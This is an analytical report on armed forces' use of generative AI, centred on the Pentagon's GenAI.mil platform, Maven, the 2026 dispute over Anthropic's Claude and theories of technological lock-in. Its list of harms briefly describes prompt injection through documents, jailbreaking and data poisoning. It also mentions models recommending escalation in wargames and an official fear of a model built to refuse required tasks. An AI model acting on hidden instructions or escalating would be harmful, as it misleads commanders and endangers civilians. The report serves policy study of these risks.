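# Anticipating the harms of military generative AI before it becomes entrenched

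## What armed forces use generative AI for

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or plans on request. Armed forces now use it widely, mostly large language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for work ranging from travel paperwork to preparing air strikes. Most public information about this comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) opened a generative AI platform to about three million people in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on its classified networks.

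Tools like these tend to get harder to withdraw the longer people work with them, because staff build habits around them and commanders write them into training and plans. It is therefore best to look early for any harm they may do. Researchers, lawyers and military testers have several ways of doing this, and which one is suitable depends on what the tool is used for. A method that works well on a chatbot for drafting memos may be close to useless on a system that ranks targets.

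### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word fragment well, and then train it further to follow instructions. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

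No step in that loop checks whether the answer is true. The models are useful because the most likely sentence is often true. But when the training text covered a subject poorly, or the question is unusual, a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one, and it will read just as smoothly. Engineers call these false statements hallucinations.

How often hallucinations occur depends heavily on the task. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, cites HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of its short factual questions and, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Developers have replaced their models several times since, so the spread between 27 and 85 percent is probably more informative than either figure.

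The randomness of a model's answers also causes problems. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got additional suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but they still considered the inconsistency a major concern for any military application, since a good answer in one test is only limited evidence of how the model will answer later.

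Engineers can reduce hallucination by adding a search step that gives the model relevant documents along with the question. The Pentagon's platform has this feature, and the War Department (2025) said at the launch that it "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but gave no figures.

A chatbot returns text, and the person reading it decides what to do next. An agent is a model with tools and a goal that carries out several steps without a person directing each one. Software around the model lets it query a database, run code or fill in a form, then feeds the result back as text, from which the model generates the next step. An agent's mistake in one step can therefore carry into the next without anyone acting on it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody does.

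### Four groups of use, by what an error costs

Office work is the largest group of uses, and errors in it are mostly recoverable, such as a wasted afternoon or an order for the wrong part. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's government business as saying that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* describes one case, which Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, recounted at a conference in April 2026. He said that a team responsible for a report the Pentagon owed to Congress had lost people, so he told them to use the department's AI platform and do their best. A week later they told him it was the best report they had written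 in five years. The article notes that he did not identify the report. As far as outsiders can tell, only the people who produced it judged its quality. Errors in a report to Congress can also do more harm than errors in routine paperwork, because legislators may act on what it says.

Errors do more harm in intelligence analysis, because later decisions rest on them and because they are hard to notice when an analyst has used a model to get through a thousand pages instead of reading them. The best public example is the Maven Smart System, software that the company Palantir builds for the US military to combine intelligence and manage targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on unpublished Palantir documentation to describe one of the system's tools, Maven Threads, which lets users run analyses on documents they upload. Sean Batir,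 a former chief technology officer of the Maven programme, has also described language models taking in thousands of detections from imagery and picking out patterns over time.

The detections come from computer vision, an older kind of AI that finds and labels objects in pictures. It is easy to confuse with generative AI in news reports about "AI targeting", but the two fail differently. Testers can use a set of labelled photographs to count how often a vision model labels a bus as a missile launcher. A generated summary of a thousand detections can omit important details, emphasise the wrong ones or invent a pattern, and testers have no set of correct answers to check it against.

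A planning error, such as a bad assumption about fuel or an enemy's likely response, may affect every unit involved. There is little public information about how armed forces use generative AI for planning. *Drawing the Line* (Fudan University, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project named Agent Network for campaign planning, battle management and decision support, but this is what the Pentagon intends to do, not what it has achieved. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed courses of action and pushes parts of one forward from the same window. CSIS points out that the demonstration showed features the company was still planning.

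Armed forces use generative AI in targeting, where an error can kill people and cannot be undone. Maven's computer vision draws a box around a possible target in a satellite or drone feed. The user selects it, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can then order the strike and watch the effects in the same system. With language models, users can also question this material in plain English, interpret what an adversary may be doing and draft options. An anonymous US official quoted by CSIS said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure has a published method, and neither measures how often the targets were correct. The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, and US forces were using the system widely against Iran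 when Bloomberg (2026) reported on it in March.

In planning and targeting, the software is formally a decision-support system, which means it informs or recommends a decision and a person makes it. Experiments are needed to test how much that person really decides.

The four groups overlap. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use Maven and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. A summary written for office work can end up in a planning file and then inform a targeting decision without anyone rechecking its reliability.

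### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's department-wide platform for commercial generative AI. It opened on 9 December 2025, following smaller in-house chatbots such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT. Any service member, civilian employee or contractor of the department may use it. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that about 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026.

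The Pentagon started with one model, Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Elon Musk's company. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* recommended all three as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". This is sensible up to a point, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

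The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal does not include Claude. Officials had planned to include it, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for any lawful purpose. The department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

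The platform accepts only data that is sensitive but unclassified. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", based on how sensitive the data they hold may be, and GenAI.mil's models are cleared for Level 5, the highest level for unclassified material. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Unnamed officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon also said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). They were stating a preference, and only about this platform.

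On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced separate agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle later that day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, and lists the purposes as data synthesis, situational understanding and help with decisions in "complex operational environments". Level 6 covers secret data, while Level 7 is a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details.

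The contracts are not public. Fudan University's analysts, relying on press accounts, describe a classified Google agreement that allows "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human control, but gives Google no power to veto a lawful operation. If these accounts are accurate, the limits on use in intelligence, planning and targeting depend mostly on how the government interprets the law and its own rules.

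### What is known outside the United States

The evidence quickly becomes sparser. It is strongest for NATO, which bought a version of Maven for its operational command in March 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. CSIS also lists NATO allies among the system's users. It is unclear how much of Maven's generative AI the alliance has switched on. A NATO research group is also studying military applications of language models.

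The same Wikipedia article describes a British partnership with Palantir from September 2025 on AI for military decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. This shows what the British government plans to buy, but it is weak evidence of what British forces use today.

Israel and Ukraine have used AI in war, but their best-known systems are probably not generative. Israel's Gospel and Lavender produced targeting recommendations on a very large scale. Ukraine's Delta combines drone, satellite and sensor data, and can now recognize targets automatically. Kreps (2025) discusses all three in *AI on the Frontline* but does not describe any of them as a language model, and she notes that public reporting does not make clear even what data Gospel uses.

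The largest gap in the evidence is on China. Fudan University's long analysis of military AI covers American systems but not those Chinese forces have fielded, so it can't be used to compare the two. For now, general claims about military generative AI apply mainly to the Pentagon.

### The harms at issue

Six kinds of harm come up again and again in the literature, each with a fairly simple mechanism.

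- Factual error: the model generates likely text, so a wrong grid reference looks as finished as a right one.
- Over-reliance: people accept a machine's output when other evidence should have made them doubt it (automation bias), and the War on the Rocks commentary argues that articulate advice with precise coordinates invites this.
- Leakage or manipulation of data: a soldier pastes sensitive material into an unapproved public tool, or an adversary hides instructions in a document that the model will later process (prompt injection).
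- Escalation: a model recommends harsher moves than the situation calls for, as Johansson and Riihonen note from earlier research with wargames.
- Unlawful harm to civilians: targets arrive faster than staff can verify them, so an outdated database entry or a misidentified building next door gets through.
- Loss of human skill: people who hand a task to software stop practising it, and after a while they can no longer tell when the software is wrong.

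These harms do not all appear at the same time. A tester can look for factual errors in an afternoon, but loss of skill may take years to appear, by which time the people who remember the old way of working have left. Anyone who tests the model without its users will miss over-reliance, because it occurs in the users.

### Testing, and what an approval covers

Test and evaluation means checking whether a system works, is safe and suits its use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to test AI systems under realistic conditions. Testers should measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does something nobody intended. They should examine the people and the machine together. They should also keep an independent set of test data that includes situations unlike the training data. The developers should never see this test data,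 since a system will look better than it is if they know what it will be tested on.

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, exactly a year before GenAI.mil opened. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI. The department wrote that it would extend the manual to generative AI systems once test procedures for them "mature".

There are real reasons for the delay. A general chatbot has no single assigned task to score, and its supplier may change the underlying model at any time. That is why the War on the Rocks commentary calls it obsolete to test a system once and then deploy it permanently. Still, the exclusion meant that the Pentagon's main manual for realistic AI testing did not cover its most widely available AI.

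A system needs an authority to operate before it goes on a government network. *Authorization to operate*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines this as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The work behind that decision can be serious. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a model for GenAI.mil is "arduous", with one agency building the closed environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

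The approval concerns the network and the data. If a supply officer asks ChatGPT Mil how many spare rotor blades a base holds, the approval is a reason to think that the question will not leak, but not that the answer will be right.

Most critics of the approval process want it to go faster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it slow and duplicative, and says assessors rarely understand both the newest software and the mission, which produces "compliance theater rather than real security". The Department of Defense (2024) had complained earlier, in the summary of its generative AI study group, Task Force Lima, that the technology's security problems were outpacing the old procedures. The Pentagon is now piloting AI agents to do some of the paperwork, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. A faster process may well be better,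 but it would still assess only security.

Task Force Lima also recommended putting test and evaluation teams inside pilot projects, where they could check the AI's answers as well as the network. Maven, by contrast, was already in use in a war when a Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026, reported by Bloomberg, said that making the system a formal acquisition programme would "enable rigorous testing and evaluation standards".

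## Theories of why fielded technology becomes hard to change

The usual starting point is the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

One of Collingridge's cases is lead in petrol. Refiners added lead because it let engines run at higher compression, and car makers then designed engines that needed that fuel. By the time the public was seriously worried about the health effects, removing the lead meant changing refineries and engines together. Collingridge called this state entrenchment, meaning that other things have adjusted to the technology, so nobody can change it on its own.

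Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was mostly hopeless, because someone deciding about a new technology usually can't even list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct afterwards. The criteria are how soon an error would come to light, how much it would cost to correct, whether the choice leaves other options open, and how large the loss would be if the choice turned out to be wrong. By these criteria, a slightly worse tool that a command can drop next month may be a better choice than a superior one that it must keep for ten years.

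Suppose a logistics command wants a language model to draft its supply plans. It could keep the model easy to replace by renting it by the month, storing the command's data in a form that any other model can read, and having a few planners continue to write a tenth of the plans by hand. The command can do this without knowing what will go wrong, but these precautions cost money, and the planners' posts will look redundant in a budget review.

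The dilemma is probably too stark. Entrenchment and knowledge of harms both grow gradually, and knowledge grows much faster for some harms than for others. The dilemma hardly arises for factual errors. It is most severe for loss of skill, because the long use that erodes skill also entrenches the system.

### How an early lead can lock in the worse option

Collingridge described entrenchment mostly through cases. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a mechanism for it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His central assumption is increasing returns to adoption: a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. A language model could become more valuable in this way as colleagues share instructions that work, programmers connect it to other software, and the supplier learns from its customers.

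In an example adapted from Arthur's paper, military units choose between models A and B one at a time, and each takes whichever is worth more to it that day. Model A is worth 10 points plus 1 for every unit already using it. Model B is harder to set up and starts at 4 points, but gains 3 for every unit already using it.

| Units already using the model | Value of A to the next unit | Value of B to the next unit |
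|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 19 |
| 9 | 19 | 31 |

The first unit takes A because it offers 10 points and B offers 4. The second also takes A, which now offers 11, while B still offers 4 because nobody is using it. By the tenth unit, A offers 19 points and B still offers 4. Every unit has chosen sensibly, but the ten have 145 points between them and would have had 175 if all had taken B. No unit can achieve the higher total alone, since the first to leave A gets only 4 points.

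In Arthur's main version, users have different tastes and arrive in random order. Suppose units are choosing between two models, A and B. Half prefer A by 3 points, half prefer B by 3, and each existing user of a model adds 1 point to its value. If enough units that prefer A happen to arrive early to put A four users ahead, even a unit that prefers B will do better with A, and from then on everyone takes A. Arthur proved that one technology always ends up with the whole market here, and that nobody can tell in advance which. If a model's value did not depend on how many others used it, an early lead would have no effect and each unit would follow its own taste.

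Economists disagree about how often this happens. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. They have also argued that if a switch is worth more than it costs, somebody can usually profit by organising it. The users in Arthur's model choose separately, but a defence minister can organise a switch by ordering all ten units to move on the same day. This kind of lock-in should therefore be weaker in a military than in a market, provided that someone at the top knows the other option is better and wants to move.

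### Channels of entrenchment in the military

A generative AI system could become hard to remove from a military in at least seven ways. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Contracts are the most familiar reason that fielded technology becomes hard to change. A long contract commits money, and if it leaves data with the supplier, it also puts any later supplier at a disadvantage. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), an opinion article, asserts that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers did not secure the rights. The article names no contract. If the claim is right, a new supplier would start without data that the old one has, but the size of that disadvantage is conjecture.

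Accreditation favours suppliers that have already been through it. Anthropic waited 18 months for the security clearance that let it support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry estimate that a single authority to operate takes twelve to eighteen months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported one taking less than six. But the Pentagon went from one supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to agreements with eight in May 2026, about two months after it broke with Anthropic. Some of the eight had begun the process earlier, but senior officials still seem able to speed it up when they want to.

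The best-supported explanation is that workflows come to depend on a particular model. People adjust their instructions to how one model behaves, and an agent that passes text through several steps may fail if a new model formats an answer differently, so someone has to retest every agent after a switch. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep Pentagon contracts once Claude was banned. They were arguing on Anthropic's side, so they had reason to stress the disruption, but software built on one model would probably need at least some rework.

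It is less clear how entrenched these tools are at the Pentagon. According to Fudan University, the department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil within five months of its launch. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official with access to the platform who complained in September 2026, "I can't build agents." If many of the agents in the official count are little more than saved instructions, moving them to another model would be easy.

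Training is well under way. A GenAI.mil task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July 2026, and another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once. These habits probably transfer from one chatbot to the next, so they would make it harder for the department to give up generative AI than to change suppliers.

Doctrine could also make a fielded system hard to change if planners come to count on a pace that people cannot reach unaided. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have publicly committed to a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with the Maven Smart System. A staff without the software could not work nearly that fast. This pace is still only a goal, however, and the idea that war plans would come to fail without the tool is conjecture.

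The evidence for lost skills comes from other professions. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the aid was introduced, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22 percent of patients examined without the aid. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and reading an intelligence report is a different task from watching a video of a bowel. The study therefore shows only that a similar loss of skill is plausible in the military.

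Removal would be hardest where staff had been cut, because nobody would be left to take the work back. The team that lost people and then wrote its report to Congress with GenAI.mil fits this pattern, but it is one anecdote. The documented cuts mostly affected the people who check systems. Kane and Chaudhry write that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut by roughly half the staff of the operational test office, which oversees realistic testing independently of the programmes tested. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office also lost staff. These cuts make it less likely that anyone will notice a reason to remove a system, which in Collingridge's terms is just as bad as making it harder to remove.

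### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove a widely used model from its systems because of a dispute over contract terms. This is the closest thing to a test of these theories, though nobody involved claimed to have found that the model was harming operations.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without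 restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California ruling that these threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In the formal version on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all parts of the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

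#### The case on each side

The government's argument is most convincing on the question of authority. Officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight, and a supplier that can attach conditions to an essential tool has a say in that decision that nobody gave it. The America First Policy Institute argued in support of the government that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its two limits if the department called to ask. A commander would understandably not want to make that call in the middle of an operation.

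Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during an operation. This part of the case held up less well, because the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government then shifted to the concern that Anthropic might corrupt future versions before delivery.

Anthropic based its case partly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In May, the company's lawyer argued that if the government doesn't trust the model, it can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down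 on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the department had needed to act quickly.

#### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results. In California, Judge Lin blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the designation did not meet the terms of the law it was based on. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers lawfully.

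The federal appeals court in Washington handled the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict", and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

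On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. As of December 2026, then, the second designation is in force and the litigation continues.

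#### How far use continued

The military kept using Claude after the order to stop. American forces were striking Iran by 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement, and Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude. Civilian agencies stopped much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

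On 10 September, with the 180 days already over, Michael told reporters about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The report came a little over seven months after the first order and about five weeks after the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

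Judge Lin noted April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. It is unclear whether the agency still uses the model.

### What kind of lock-in was it?

The removal is fairly good evidence against strong lock-in to a single model supplier. Claude had been the only frontier model on the most secret networks, and people were using it in a war, yet the Pentagon replaced it in months. Under Arthur's model, this may have been possible because an order from the top moved everyone together, so no unit had to leave first. The way Claude is updated also helped. According to the California ruling, each new version completely replaces the old one after the cloud companies and the Pentagon have tested it, so the department already had some practice at swapping models.

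Replacing Claude did have a downside, but no published figure measures it. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had helped bring about the change and Sankar's company sells Maven, so neither was likely to report that it had gone badly. Comparing error rates before and after the change would be much more useful than either statement.

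The missed deadline also has more than one possible explanation. The contrast with the civilian agencies suggests that a model is harder to remove when it is built into other systems than when staff open it in a browser. But a court had blocked some of the orders for most of the period, so legal caution may explain part of the delay. Seven months is also a long time if a system is being removed because it is doing harm.

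Nobody tested whether the department was locked in to generative AI itself. Every public account of the replacement describes one language model taking over from another, and the department was expanding its use of such models at the time. It may have been unable to do the work without them, or able but unwilling, and the record would look the same either way. Whether it could do without them matters because most of the harms at issue, such as invented facts and over-reliance, are common to all current language models, so changing suppliers would not remove them. A better test would be to take the tool away from a few units for a week and see whether they can still do the job.

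A third possibility is that the military becomes dependent on the software around the model. Maven no longer uses Claude, but Maven itself is still in service and its use has spread. If the Pentagon found a serious fault in how Maven presents targets, it would have to replace the screens, data connections and training of every combatant command. Seven other companies on the classified networks are available to replace the model supplier, but Palantir has no equivalent alternatives. This is an inference from how the system is built, since no one has tried to remove Maven.

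The Pentagon presented its agreements with eight companies as a way to avoid lock-in, and Michael called reliance on one model a mistake whatever one thinks of the dispute. This approach fits Collingridge's argument. But a presidential memorandum of 5 June, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly seek to limit how the government uses their AI. The Pentagon can now change suppliers more easily, but each supplier has less reason to say that its model is unfit for a particular task. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" AI. He means the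 technology as a whole, and having more suppliers does little to reduce that dependence.

### Is anticipation just speculation?

Some scholars doubt that looking ahead is a good use of time. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known version of this argument in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), which criticizes debates about nanotechnology and brain implants. He wrote that such debates begin with an "if", such as a device that could read thoughts, and move to a "then", such as an urgent problem of mental privacy. Along the way, people forget that the "if" was a supposition and treat the problem as if it had already arrived. Because only a limited number of people have the time and training to think about ethics, he argued, the imagined problem takes attention away from real ones.

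Parts of the Anthropic dispute fit this description well. The government feared a corrupted update that nobody had found, and Anthropic wanted limits on uses that the Pentagon had not publicly said it planned. Meanwhile, as Kane and Chaudhry complain, no one could say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. That question concerned a system already in use, and officials could have answered part of it by checking a sample of the identifications.

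Nordmann's objection is weaker against the harms of ordinary military use. More than a million people already use these tools, so their use is no longer hypothetical. Entrenchment also gives a reason to look ahead that he does not really answer. If people wait until a harm is certain, they may by then have lost the easier ways of dealing with it.

Two schools of thought accept much of his criticism of prediction and propose alternatives. One is constructive technology assessment, which developed in the Netherlands in the 1980s. Johan Schot and Arie Rip set out its approach in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997). Its practitioners bring users and critics into the design work while engineers are still making choices, instead of sending a forecast to parliament. They also favour trying a technology in a small protected setting first, an idea close to staged rollout.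 For a military planning tool, the staff officers who will have to use it and a lawyer who will have to defend its results might sit with the developers while they decide what appears on the screen.

In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, calls for society to build a general capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity has three parts: foresight, which means thinking through several plausible futures without betting on one; engagement with the public; and integration of social questions into laboratory work. Guston compares anticipation to physical exercise. Someone who lifts weights becomes better able to move heavy objects without predicting which ones they will need to move.

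This answers Nordmann up to a point. An exercise about a faulty targeting summary can be worth holding even if that particular fault never occurs, because the staff learn who has the authority to switch the system off and whether they can work without it. But the exercise still takes time from people who could be checking real outputs, so the choice of scenarios matters, and those closest to current use have the better claim. (Some officials would say that fast fielding is the better teacher.)

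A harder problem is that both schools developed their methods for civilian science, where outsiders can usually visit the laboratory. The public cannot take part on a classified network, and Fudan University's analysis notes that even some members of Congress struggle to get technical details. The work then falls to insiders with clearances and some independence, such as testers and military lawyers. The capacity Guston describes has to exist in particular offices, and two of those offices at the Pentagon have been losing staff.

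## Expert risk assessment and legal review before use

The earliest way to look for harm is to have experts in weapons, software and law assess the system before anyone uses it. They can work from a description alone, when stopping a project may only mean not signing a contract. Structured judgement takes them through fixed steps so that they don't settle on the first danger that comes to mind. They set out what the system is for, list the ways it could do harm, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide whether to accept the risk, reduce it or give up the project.

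Legal review is narrower than risk assessment. Lawyers ask whether international law or their own government's rules would allow the system. Their review depends heavily on what counts as a weapon, which is hard to decide for generative AI because most of it only gives advice.

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river. A planning assistant reads the intelligence reports, maps and supply tables and drafts three courses of action, and the commander picks one. The first draft sends tanks over a bridge whose weight limit the model made up. The second puts artillery beside a clinic because the model left the clinic out of its summary of a long report. All three drafts read well, and after a few weeks of good results the staff stop drafting their own plans.

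### A risk assessment of generative AI in weapons

Vincent Boulanin, who directs AI research at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, carried out an assessment of this kind in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025). He first identified what the technology might add to a weapon: synthetic images for training its sensors, a better understanding of its surroundings, the ability to take orders in ordinary speech, and the ability to replan when conditions change. He then asked how each of these could go wrong. A weapon that turns speech into a plan might misinterpret the order and enter territory it was meant to avoid. One that talks to enemy soldiers might miss an attempt to surrender if it handles their language badly.

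Boulanin sorts the hazards by cause. Accidents come from poor performance or from using a system in a setting it wasn't meant for. Adversaries can cause harm by corrupting the data a model learns from or by bypassing its restrictions with prompts (jailbreaking). Structural risks can arise even when the software works. Commanders can become detached from the battlefield, faster fighting can leave them less time to think, and it can become harder to determine who was responsible.

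Even in a document of under twenty pages, an assessment like this would identify all the planning assistant's faults, at least by type. The invented weight limit and the missing clinic are both performance failures. The staff's problem is automation bias, and Boulanin's list of remedies includes measures against it.

Boulanin was better at identifying what could go wrong than at predicting how fast the technology would arrive. In April 2025 he expected generative AI to enter weapons slowly, starting with supporting functions such as maintenance and navigation, because it did not meet armed forces' reliability standards for critical software. Developers would also need people with security clearances and military expertise to label the training data, and such people are scarce. Less than a year later, US forces were using a language model in Maven during the strikes on Iran. Maven is decision-support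 software, and Boulanin had expected early use in intelligence analysis, so his forecast was partly right. He had also warned that rivalry and commercial pressure might lead some forces to adopt the technology too soon.

Boulanin rules out simply accepting the risk. He thinks there is a reasonable case for a pause until there are proper ways to measure reliability, but expects the United States, China and Russia to reject one because none would trust the others to comply. He therefore recommends reducing the risk through measures such as limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use, training for operators, and reporting of incidents. He also wants developers to test each system for one well-defined use and validate it again after every significant update.

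The argument against a pause is weaker for a single tool than for the technology as a whole, because an army can keep one model out of one job without a treaty. For example, the brigade could use the assistant to draft the supply annex but not for any work on the artillery plan. Boulanin's own list includes advice not to use a weapon when nobody can anticipate and control its effects, which amounts to avoiding the risk case by case. His demand for one well-defined use may be the hardest to meet, because staff can use GenAI.mil for almost any unclassified task.

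Boulanin wrote the note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. The commission's own report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), followed in September. It mainly recommends that developers and armed forces build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout a system's life. It sets out three guiding principles, five core recommendations and guidance for each stage of a system's life, and proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. The commission also catalogued military uses well beyond autonomous weapons, so its advice would apply to the planning assistant from the start of its design.

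Governments are free to ignore that advice. The British, Dutch, Spanish, South Korean, Singaporean and Kenyan defence ministries commented on the commission's work, but its acknowledgements list no American, Chinese or Russian ministry.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds the roughly 175 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not joined, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. Each state organises its own review and need not publish the result, so outsiders rarely learn whether lawyers reviewed a weapon or what they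 concluded.

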